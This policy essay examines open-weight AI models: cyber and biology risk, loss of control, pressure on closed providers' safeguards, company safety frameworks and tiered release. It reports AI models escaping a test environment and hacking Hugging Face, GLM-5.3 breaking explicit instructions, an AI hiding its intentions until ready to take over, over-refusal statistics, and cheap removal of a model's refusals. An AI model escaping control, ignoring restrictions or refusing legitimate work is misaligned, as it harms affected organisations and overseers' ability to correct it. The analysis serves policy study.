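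Open models probably help careful defenders a great deal but do little for slow ones. Software companies with automatic updates could end up safer, while hospitals, local governments and owners of old equipment face more attacks in the meantime. A combined total for both groups would hide this important difference.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into the download site Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to use closed models to help with its defence, but they didn't provide that help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts this and adds that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused when the company's own team asked for a security scan of a program called OpenWorker.

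The refusals show that a safeguard against hacking can also stop the victim of a hack from investigating it. Requests from attackers and victims look alike, since a person who wants to understand an attack has to ask how it works. Kapoor and colleagues had pointed out in 2024 that closed providers would struggle to tell legitimate searches for software flaws from malicious ones.

It is less clear that Hugging Face needed a model that anybody could download. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer their strongest hacking models to registered organisations, and a provider could approve likely victims in advance. That would not help a company that had never registered, and one in Hugging Face's position might reasonably prefer not to send its security records to the firm whose models had just attacked it. A company that runs a model on its own servers avoids both problems.

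GLM-5.2 was not the most capable model available. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its hacking skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Hugging Face still found it good enough. The case is therefore a good argument for keeping competent open models available to defenders, but a weaker one for publishing each new model that is better at attacking.

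Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concludes more broadly that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Hugging Face is a technology company with excellent engineers, so its success is weak evidence of how a hospital would have coped.

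### Why biology may favour attackers

In the statement Anthropic published in July, Dario Amodei rejected the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology. He worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines.

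The difference lies partly in how quickly a defence spreads. A programmer who fixes a flaw can send the fix to a billion computers overnight. Even if an AI helps scientists design a vaccine on the first day, people still have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and persuade the public to take them. A better model shortens the design stage, which is only a small part of the delay.

There is much less evidence on biology than on hacking. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in obtaining the information needed for a biological attack. Those studies used far weaker models than today's, so they provide little evidence about K3 or its successors. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but answering more of them does not necessarily help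 an attacker.

Amodei himself treats the asymmetry as a question to test before release, and it would make little sense to test it by publishing the weights. Biology is also the field where filtering the training data works best. A developer that filters its data and publishes the results of attacks on the filtered model would have a much better case for release than one that only reports how often the model refuses.

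### Loss of control in open models

A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it. This differs from misuse, where the model does what a malicious person wants.

Most research on preventing loss of control assumes that the organisation running the AI takes basic precautions, such as monitoring what it does and shutting it down if something looks wrong. Thousands of people may run the same open model, with no single operator who can be relied on to take these precautions, and one reckless user could be enough to cause a loss of control. In 2023 an anonymous developer gave an early AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It achieved nothing, but future attempts will use better models.

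GLM-5.3 already breaks some rules. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular explicitly told it not to, and used that code to reach correct answers. Pogorelec reports that Irregular advises operators to monitor the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and to test how reliably it follows restrictions before giving it more autonomy. A hospital might follow that advice, but nobody can make every user follow it.

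Scott Alexander thinks the danger of a takeover by open models is limited. On Astral Codex Ten, he estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones. If companies learn to make their own models safe while open ones remain dangerous, the closed models will have that time to warn people and plan a response. Even afterwards, he expects the balance between attack and defence to favour people with the stronger, safer models.

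His reply depends on companies solving the problem first, and he says himself that nobody currently knows how to align AI. It also requires them to tell the public about warning signs promptly, even when that would hurt their business. OpenAI's precautions failed in the Hugging Face breach, so a responsible operator does not guarantee safety. But OpenAI disclosed what happened and could switch off the models involved, which no company could do for every copy of an open model.

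Drago and Laine argue that spreading AI widely would make a takeover harder, because a rogue system would face many other capable AIs working for different people. A single company's AI running most of the economy would face much less resistance. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the other AIs do not share the rogue system's fault. If most were copies of one open model, a hidden flaw could affect them all at once. Diversity among models therefore matters more than the number of copies. Users who retrain an open model in different ways may provide only some of that diversity, because fine-tuning can leave a hidden behaviour in place.

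### Waiting for the first serious harm

Alexander would let open release continue until it causes visible damage. He reasons that the public resists paying to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly, sometimes too strongly, after the first one. He therefore thinks people who want restrictions should save their political influence for dangers where acting after the first disaster would be too late. He includes takeover by a superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

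He does not put hacking there. If criminals use open models to cause billions of dollars in damage, he expects governments to ban those models long before the internet collapses. He applies similar reasoning to biological terrorism, which has usually failed. The median death toll is zero in the incidents listed on Wikipedia that did not involve states. He thinks AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier, and that a ban would follow as soon as an AI-assisted attack killed two people.

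Alexander concedes that attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. Suppose serious attempts happen at random, on average once every two years. Getting from twice as deadly to about a thousand times as deadly takes nine doublings. If AI doubles the deadliness every four months, that takes three years, and the chance of no attempt in that time is about 22%. If it doubles every two months, the chance is about 47%. Alexander also expects AI to make attempts more frequent. If it tripled their frequency, the 47% would fall to about 11%. These rates are invented, but they show that his argument depends heavily on how often attempts happen and how fast AI makes them deadlier, and nobody knows either.

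People also have to recognise the warning. Attacks by people using AI agents rose sharply in autumn 2026, and the British government's experts named open models as one of the tools involved. By early December, neither Britain nor the United States had banned open models in response. Alexander could fairly answer that the damage was not yet large enough, or that governments were right not to react to ordinary attacks that good security would have stopped. But when attackers can use open models and resold access interchangeably, the link between an early harm and open release may not be clear enough for anyone to act on.

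A ban would also come too late to remove existing copies of GLM-5.3. Waiting is a much safer policy for hacking than for biology. Defenders can repair software after an attack, but a model that helps with a first small biological attack might also be able to help with a far larger one.

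## Whether open models push closed providers to loosen their safeguards

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 did not remove any safeguard from Claude or ChatGPT. It could still weaken those safeguards indirectly, if Anthropic and OpenAI relax their rules to keep customers who can now get similar help elsewhere. The argument that open models have this effect depends on four premises:

1. Some users dislike the restrictions on closed models.
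2. Open models let those users leave.
3. Enough of them leave, or threaten to, that the provider loses serious money.
4. The provider responds by loosening its safeguards, and not by cutting its price, improving its model or letting the users go.

The reasoning is consistent with the bargaining formula, in which a safeguard that a user dislikes counts against the provider, as a higher price would. But a provider can loosen its safeguards by refusing fewer requests, spending less on safety, releasing models sooner, or writing rules that allow weaker safeguards when its rivals have none, and the evidence differs for each.

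### Who leaves because of restrictions

Some users dislike the restrictions. Scott Alexander calls them "increasingly-nanny-state-like" on Astral Codex Ten, and describes how quickly Claude Fable stopped helping when he asked it about biology. Security testers have a stronger complaint, because the refusals stop them from doing their jobs. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says that commercial providers regularly refuse to help testers attack systems they have written permission to attack. Its *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) describes running open weights locally as "currently the only way to do that work reliably". Hugging Face turned to an open model for a similar reason during its breach.

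There is much less evidence that there are many such users. OpenAI says that most open models compete "not at the frontier, but on cost, control, and latency". OpenAI has an interest in presenting its own models as more advanced, but usage on OpenRouter fits its description, since customers there mostly send open models cheap, high-volume work. A company that moves routine translation to a much cheaper model has probably never had a request refused. Closed providers don't publish how many customers they lose over restrictions, so outsiders can't measure this directly.

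A provider also loses little when a customer leaves if it cannot serve everyone who wants to buy. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan in September 2026 because it was short of computing power. If a security researcher annoyed by its restrictions had cancelled that month, OpenAI could have given the capacity to another customer. Restrictions would cost the company more if it had spare chips.

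Anthropic's sales show no sign that customers were leaving because of strict rules. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts the company's revenue at more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $3.8 billion a month. By the end of July, a month after Fable 5 and its filters returned, revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, or about $5.4 billion a month. Sales might have grown even faster without the filters. But OpenAI was under more commercial pressure that summer. Its investors were disappointed that its quarterly revenue had grown only 18%, to $6.7 billion, and they were comparing it with Anthropic, another closed provider.

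### Fewer refusals and weaker refusals

Closed models refuse fewer harmless requests than they used to. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released that August, to give a partial, safe answer to many questions that earlier models would have refused outright.

A provider can block fewer questions without making its model less safe. Suppose a filter checks a million biology questions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. It blocks 90 of the dangerous questions and 20,000 harmless ones. Engineers might improve the filter so that it blocks only 5,000 harmless questions and still stops 90 dangerous ones. If the provider instead makes the filter less sensitive, it might also block only 5,000 harmless questions, but stop just 60 dangerous ones. Customers would notice the same improvement in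 both cases, so a researcher has to test the model on dangerous requests as well as harmless ones to tell them apart.

At least one important filter has improved in the first way. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that checks prompts and answers for help with weapons. In tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24% and blocked an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a new version increased computing by only about 1% and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The fourth premise is therefore less certain, because a provider that wants to annoy fewer customers can spend money on a more accurate filter.

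Some changes did loosen safeguards. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would relax restrictions OpenAI had introduced because of mental health concerns, and would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI then postponed the erotica feature more than once. Open models had offered erotica for years, but so had closed companion apps, and Elon Musk's closed model Grok had recently gained a flirtatious companion. The announcement is decent evidence that companies loosen rules their customers dislike, but it does little to show that open models were the cause.

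Customers can also get a rule changed by complaining rather than leaving, which Hirschman calls voice. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes an Anthropic policy of June 2026 that could silently degrade answers for users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Researchers objected that the company was changing the model's behaviour without telling anyone, and Anthropic reversed the policy within the month. The researchers may have had more influence because they could switch to open models, but Konwinski describes criticism, not lost customers. The policy also protected Anthropic's business at least as much as it protected the public.

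### Money for safety

A provider that loses revenue to cheap open models might cut its safety staff before anything customers would miss. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report is right, linking the change to open models would require evidence of the company's reasons.

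OpenAI increased another kind of safety spending that same month. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it began monitoring the most capable ones during training and internal use, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. 刘 explains that this adds roughly 20% to the cost of only the computing that OpenAI monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, therefore overstates the cost by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If OpenAI monitored a quarter of its computing, the added cost would be 5% of the total.

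Even 5% is a lot for a company that is turning subscribers away. Companies that host GLM-5.3 have no comparable overhead, so competition from open models should have discouraged OpenAI from accepting this one, but it did so after a very public accident.

### Faster release

Competition could also lead a provider to release a model before testing it properly. The best recent case is OpenAI's handling of its Astra model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety rules. On 18 August, it said it had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, it confirmed the critical rating in *Path to Astra* and said the model required stronger safeguards for release. It had launched Astra by 11 September.

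Five weeks is a short time to discover that a model is unusually dangerous, build defences and release it. But OpenAI did slow down, two weeks after the latest round of open competition from Moonshot and Z.ai began with Kimi K3. Altman told staff that he might seek a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* said he would probably find it hard to get all the frontier developers to agree. Mark Zuckerberg, for one, was arguing that the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026).

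Open models limit how long such a pause could last. If open models are four months behind and their developers keep working at the same speed, closed labs that all stop for four months will lose their lead. The limit may be somewhat longer, because open developers that rely on distilling new closed models would slow down too. If one closed lab pauses alone, another may overtake it within weeks, so competition among closed labs probably hurries each of them more than open models do. If the closed labs agreed to pause together, open developers would become the main threat to that agreement.

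### Company rules about rivals' safeguards

Most leading developers have published rules about how they will handle dangerous abilities in their AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these rules often include conditions for halting development. Several companies also say what they might do if a rival takes fewer precautions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause, which covers a rival releasing a model with high or critical ability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than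 the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

The clause refers to "another frontier AI model developer", which would cover both Z.ai and Anthropic. It probably wasn't written with open or closed rivals specifically in mind, but its condition that OpenAI's safeguards be more protective than the rival's becomes very weak when the rival publishes weights. Anthropic removed the refusals from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for about $4,400. Almost any safeguard is more protective than one that costs so little to remove, so OpenAI could meet that condition with very little protection. It would still have to show that overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

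Anthropic used similar reasoning earlier, in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It promised to acknowledge the risk and to press the US government for regulation.

In February 2026 the company went further and removed its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of danger. That commitment had been in place since the first version of the policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company argued in a blog post that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). One executive told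 *Time* that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. The company also blamed the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. *Time* reported that Anthropic promises to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. These promises are weaker than the old one, because a company in second place can always cite the leader as a reason not to delay. They are also easy to change, and Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

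In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google said that some protections do little good unless every relevant company adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. In its Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, Meta asks whether a model would enable a catastrophe that people could not already cause with existing tools. A released open model is an existing tool, so each new one can make the next model look less dangerous by Meta's test.

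| Company and date | What rivals can affect | Which rivals count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | The safeguards it requires | Any developer that passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Google, February 2025 | Whether it adopts its own protections | Relevant companies across the field |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as a new danger | Anyone whose tools already exist |
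| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards it requires | Any frontier developer without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Whether it delays development | Competitors in general |

All five rules are about rivals in general, and open models matter only because their developers are among those rivals. The reasons the companies gave in 2025 and 2026 are therefore much better evidence that they are responding to competition in general than that open weights have a special effect.

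OpenAI has not yet replaced its clause on rivals. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, but this supplements the older rules. The new framework's section on accepting risk sorts models into fixed tiers and does not take rivals' actions into account. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. On 28 September it reported in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Whether the clause survives the rewrite is important because GLM-5.3 is close to the kind of release it describes.

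### How the accepted risk can rise step by step

Rules like these can let risk grow even if every company follows them honestly. Suppose each developer may release a model that adds up to 10% to the risk already available. If Z.ai publishes an open model that uses the whole allowance, the risk rises from 100 to 110. A closed provider can then relax its filters until its own model adds another 10%, raising the total to 121. The next open developer's 10% is measured from 121. After ten such increases, the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1¹⁰).

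This result depends on several assumptions:

- Each developer compares its model with the latest state of the world and not with a fixed date.
- Each one uses its full allowance.
- Each model's contribution multiplies the risk that was there before. If every release instead added 10% of the original risk, ten would double it. If they all helped the same criminals do the same thing, the total would rise much less.
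- Earlier models remain available.
- Defences don't improve in the meantime. If better security cut the risk by 10% after each release, the total would end up slightly lower than it started.

Open weights make a particular difference to the assumption about earlier models. A closed provider that has loosened its safeguards too far can lower the baseline again by restoring its filters, but an open release raises the baseline for as long as the model remains useful to attackers.

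Measuring added harm as a percentage can also hide it. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious attacks a year. A closed provider could please its customers by relaxing a filter, but doing so would allow eight more attacks a year. The provider refuses because an 8% increase exceeds its 5% limit. Then an open model doubles the number of attacks to 200. The same eight attacks are now only a 4% increase, so the provider relaxes the filter, even though this adds as many victims as it would have before.

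A fixed limit on total risk would stop the steady climb. If total risk could never exceed 1.5 times its 2024 level, four releases that each raised it by 10% would bring it to 1.46 times that level, and a fifth would exceed the limit. OpenAI already uses a fixed baseline for part of its test. It rates a model's biological ability by how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so new open models don't change the rating. But its clause on rivals can still reduce the safeguards required for a model with that rating.

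If only one company adopts a fixed limit on total risk and other developers push the risk past that limit, the company can release nothing, even if its own model would add almost no danger. Anthropic made essentially this point when it dropped its promise to pause. It makes more sense for a single company to limit the number of additional attacks or deaths its own model might cause, whatever its rivals do.

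Sometimes a provider should loosen its rules after an open release. If any criminal can use GLM-5.3 to find known flaws in a program, a closed model that refuses to look for them stops few attacks and hinders many defenders. Mishcon de Reya makes this argument about security work in general. The argument is weaker for tasks that open models cannot yet do, and closed models are still several months ahead in hacking. It also does not apply to safeguards that protect users. A teenager who talks to ChatGPT about suicide needs a careful answer, even if a downloadable model would give a reckless one.

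### Tighter access in 2026

Closed providers tightened their safeguards on hacking in 2026, even though open models became more capable and much more popular that year. Hacking was the subject where both kinds of model improved most visibly. This suggests that pressure from open models to loosen safeguards was not the main influence on closed providers.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, it added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Users whose requests were rerouted still got an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Wrongly flagging a harmless request this way does less harm than refusing it, so the provider can set the filter to catch more.

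OpenAI also became more cautious. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that its models' score on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI therefore began to plan as though each new model could reach its "high" level of danger. The extra safeguards for Astra followed in 2026.

Both companies also have a way to keep security professionals as customers without loosening the rules for everyone. Under a verified-access scheme, customers who prove who they are and what they do get a model that refuses less. OpenAI opened such a scheme for security work in February 2026 and released GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model for the field, in November. Because a company knows who its verified customers are, it can ban or report any it finds attacking other people.

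OpenAI's reasons for widening this access partly support the pressure argument. In an April cybersecurity plan, OpenAI wrote that advanced hacking ability was unlikely to stay within a few American labs for long, so trusted defenders needed better tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, similarly describes a brief "defender's window" before attackers catch up. OpenAI thus cites the spread of AI as a reason to relax its restrictions, but it relaxes them only for people it has checked, and the spread it describes also includes closed competitors.

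Verified access reduces the pressure only for people who can get it. A bank's security team can easily prove its identity, but a student, or a volunteer who maintains a small program under a pseudonym, may find it easier to download GLM-5.3. Mishcon de Reya favours tiers of access with real accountability, but warns about services that their owners can downgrade without notice.

Closed providers tightened their safeguards in 2026, when their models became much more dangerous and the US government was watching them. The government had forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline until the company added protections. Competition from open models was not strong enough to outweigh these influences, but it may have had some effect, because a provider could add safeguards and still be less careful than it would have been without competition.

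### Why caution can pay

Many business customers want restrictions. A bank that builds a closed model into its app would be embarrassed if the model told a customer how to make a bomb, so it may prefer a provider with strict filters. Without them, it would have to build its own. Only a few kinds of business, such as security firms and publishers of adult fiction, lose much from refusals, and they can often get separate terms.

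Lawsuits also give closed providers a reason to be cautious. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. Character.AI, a closed service for chatting with fictional characters, faced similar lawsuits and barred under-18s from open-ended chats that November. Both companies tightened their rules even though many competitors had looser ones.

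The legal position of open developers is less clear. Mishcon de Reya notes that no precedent settles whether a company is negligent if it publishes a model that someone later uses for a large attack. A victim may also find it hard to sue a foreign developer, while a closed provider with records and assets in the victim's country is much easier to sue. That legal risk gives the closed provider a reason to be careful that an open competitor may lack, but it also puts the closed provider at a cost disadvantage.

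A simplified calculation shows how open models could give a closed provider a financial reason to drop a safeguard. Suppose a filter annoys customers who pay the provider $200 million a year, and a quarter of them leave because of it. The provider loses $50 million a year in sales. But the filter also cuts half a percentage point from the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the provider $20 billion. That reduction is worth $100 million a year, so the provider keeps the filter. If a better open model comes out and three-quarters of the annoyed customers leave, the lost sales rise to $150 million a year, which is more than the filter is worth.

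If the same disaster would cost the public another $200 billion, the filter is worth a further $1 billion a year to everyone else. The provider ignores that benefit unless a court or a law makes it pay for the harm. It therefore has the strongest financial reason to be cautious where it would bear the damage itself, as in a lawsuit over a chatbot's advice, and the weakest for a pandemic, which could cost far more than any company is worth. Customer pressure would also do the most harm if it loosened safeguards against pandemics, although few customers have any legitimate use for what those safeguards block.

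### Separating open models from other rivals

Researchers could test whether open models push closed providers to loosen their safeguards by sending closed models the same set of requests every week. The set would need borderline requests that a professional might reasonably make, plainly harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. It should cover some tasks that a new open model can do and others that only closed models can do.

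Suppose that, in the two months after a strong open release, a closed model's refusals of borderline hacking requests fall from 40% to 30%. Over the same period, its refusals of borderline biology requests, where the open model is no better than its predecessor, fall from 40% to 37%. The general trend would account for about three points of the ten-point fall in hacking refusals, and the open release might account for the other seven. If refusals of plainly harmful requests stayed the same, the provider probably made its filter more accurate. Repeating the comparison after releases by closed rivals would show whether those releases have the same effect.

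Timing is the main difficulty. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026 and OpenAI launched Astra within two weeks, so a change in Claude's refusals that September could have been a response to either. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to study many releases and models from several providers. They could also track changes in companies' safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' rules on 65 weighted criteria. Repeating the exercise every few months could show whether the companies that compete most directly with open models weaken their rules more than the others.

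Providers already have better evidence than researchers can get from test questions. They know what customers say when they cancel, how many mention refusals and which model they plan to use instead. They also have records of why they changed each filter, and a provider that loosened a rule because of GLM-5.3 would probably have recorded that reason. An outside auditor with access to those records could learn more than researchers, and much faster.

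## Arrangements between a closed service and unrestricted release

A developer can give other people some control over a model without publishing its weights. The developer can let them retrain the model on the developer's servers, give copies to organisations that will run it for others, or let only approved people download it. The developer can also delay publishing the weights until others have had time to prepare. These arrangements differ in how easily a user can leave the provider, how many control points remain and whom the user has to trust.

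| Arrangement | Power to leave | Control points that remain | Whom users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the developer's servers | Users can escape the developer's rules but not the developer | All except trained refusals, which users can weaken | The developer and anyone who inspects its service |
| Copies held by several custodians | Users can change custodian and keep the model | The same ones, mostly in the custodians' hands | The custodians and the governments above them |
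| Sandbox for researchers | Very little | Nearly all | Whoever runs the sandbox |
| Download for approved people | Complete for them, for that version | Identity checks before the download, and few afterwards | Whoever approves applicants |
| Delayed release | None until the release, then complete | All until the release, then few | The developer, to publish as promised |

### Mandatory interoperability

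Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed AI representatives for everyone, also wants companies to let outsiders change what their models are loyal to. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* he calls this mandatory interoperability. A law or an industry norm would require it, and it would work roughly as follows:

1. An AI company opens its model to deep retraining. Customers can adjust all the weights, decide how the training program scores each token, and attach components that read the model's internal activity. Access through prompts alone would not be enough.
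2. Outsiders make sure the access is real. Either independent inspectors check the company's service for tampering and missing features, or the company deposits the weights with several secure third parties, which run the service themselves. Greenblatt thinks deposit may be more robust.
3. Other firms use this access to sell differently aligned versions of the same model, and compete over how faithfully each version serves its user.
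4. A narrow filter blocks help with biological weapons and similar ways of killing large numbers of people. Apart from that, the company sells access as a commodity, without terms of service that give it much control. At the very least, it publishes its terms and its process for banning users.

A hospital could then buy a version of Claude that a medical software firm had retrained to answer questions Anthropic's own version refuses. If the firm's service got worse, the hospital could switch to another firm's version of the same model.

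Greenblatt compares this to telecoms, where regulators sometimes separate the company that owns the network from those that sell services over it. Most of the technology already exists. Thinking Machines, an American company, sells Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune models with their own data and training methods while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says such access allows more misuse than an ordinary chat service but less than published weights, because the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off. It would be much harder to make a company offer such access to its best model on terms it dislikes.

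The filter would also reduce privacy. Retraining can remove a model's refusals wherever the model runs, so a filter has to be a separate program that checks prompts, answers and probably training data. A hospital that retrained a model on patient notes would have to let the custodian's software read those notes.

### Why Greenblatt prefers it to open release

Greenblatt opposes forcing companies to publish their most capable models because of the risks from bioweapons, misaligned models and AI progress too fast for people to handle. Interoperability might reduce the concentration of power in a similar way without those risks. He also expects companies to resist interoperability less, since they could earn about as much as they do now.

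One commenter on his post saw those profits as the problem, arguing that closed companies are powerful because they make a lot of money and have better AI than the public does. Open release reduces the profits, while fine-tuning access reduces neither the profits nor the companies' lead over the public. Greenblatt's separate suggestion that companies deploy models more often would narrow that lead. Another commenter replied that the firms selling retrained versions might capture some of the profit if they had enough access to push prices down.

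The bargaining formula supports the objection. In the earlier example, a provider could take at most 45 from a user, perhaps as a price of 30 and a data-sharing clause that the user would pay 15 to avoid. If interoperability frees the user from the clause but doesn't improve the user's alternatives, the provider can raise its price to 45, which would leave the user with more control but no better off overall. To make users better off, a regulator would also have to limit what the provider charges for access, as telecom regulators often do.

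Interoperability has one clear advantage over open weights. It would let people adapt the newest closed models, including ones too dangerous to publish, without the usual several-month lag.

### Who holds the copies

Having several custodians protects users if one fails or behaves badly, but gives less protection against a government. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, American custodians would probably have received the same order. A Swiss custodian would have been harder to compel, but the US government might never have allowed the weights to go to Switzerland. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post worried that a government could insist that AI representatives put its laws first, which sounds reasonable, and then rewrite the laws to take control. A government could make the same demand of every custodian.

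Each extra custodian also increases the risk that someone will steal the weights. If each has a 2% chance of losing them in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of five custodians loses them is almost 10%. The thief could then publish the model, which would be an open release that nobody had approved.

### Tiers of access

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could let only credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank does with health data. Others could run experiments on it in a sandbox without getting the weights. The paper accepts that some models may become too dangerous for any tier of openness, and that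 most of the world might then go without them.

Restricted downloads are the weakest part of this plan. In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the files publicly. A tier that depends on hundreds of people keeping the files private is likely to become an open release. A sandbox is much safer, but it gives researchers no independence, because whoever runs it can end their access.

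DeepSeek adopted a tiered system for its own models on 3 December 2026. It will rate each new model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers:

- **L1:** The model is weaker in that field than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights after a normal safety assessment.
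- **L2:** It equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must first analyse how close it is to certain red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from a new ethics committee.
- **L3:** It equals or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if the committee approves and a written assessment shows a sufficient margin of safety.

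DeepSeek's AI risk management policy treats hosting a model and releasing its weights as separate decisions. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that before publishing any weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that run on its servers. This is sensible, because people who download the model won't have those filters.

The L1 tier has the moving baseline described earlier, so whenever Moonshot publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek can publish more under its normal procedure. Outsiders will also have trouble checking the hardest decisions, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has not promised to publish its full analysis of L3 models, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Some of the committee's members come from the product and operations teams, though it can invite outside experts.

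Under the policy, DeepSeek's best models may be available to users abroad only as a hosted service. A ministry that counts on DeepSeek for independence would then have to stay with an older model or accept that it could lose access to the newer one.

### Staged release and a six-month delay

Thinking Machines, which has published two open-weight models, describes how a developer could widen access in stages. Trusted defenders would use the model first, to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get a monitored service before any release of the weights. Each step would depend on what the developer had learned about the model and on whether defences were ready, so the process might never end in a full release. Thinking Machines says it has not settled how to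 measure readiness or what evidence should justify the next step.

Z.ai used a short version of this in August, giving security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models. Two weeks was a short time for the work involved: on the day of the announcement, Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios reported that Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

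A longer delay would help more, though each extra month adds less. Suppose a new model can exploit 1,000 unknown flaws in common software. Vetted defenders get access as soon as the model is finished, and each month they fix 30% of the flaws that remain. About 840 flaws are left after two weeks and about 120 after six months. The defenders fix 300 flaws in the first month but only about 50 in the sixth.

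The benefit of the delay also depends on other developers. If a rival publishes an equally capable model at the end of April, attackers can start exploiting the 240 remaining flaws, and the last two months of the delay mostly keep the model from honest users.

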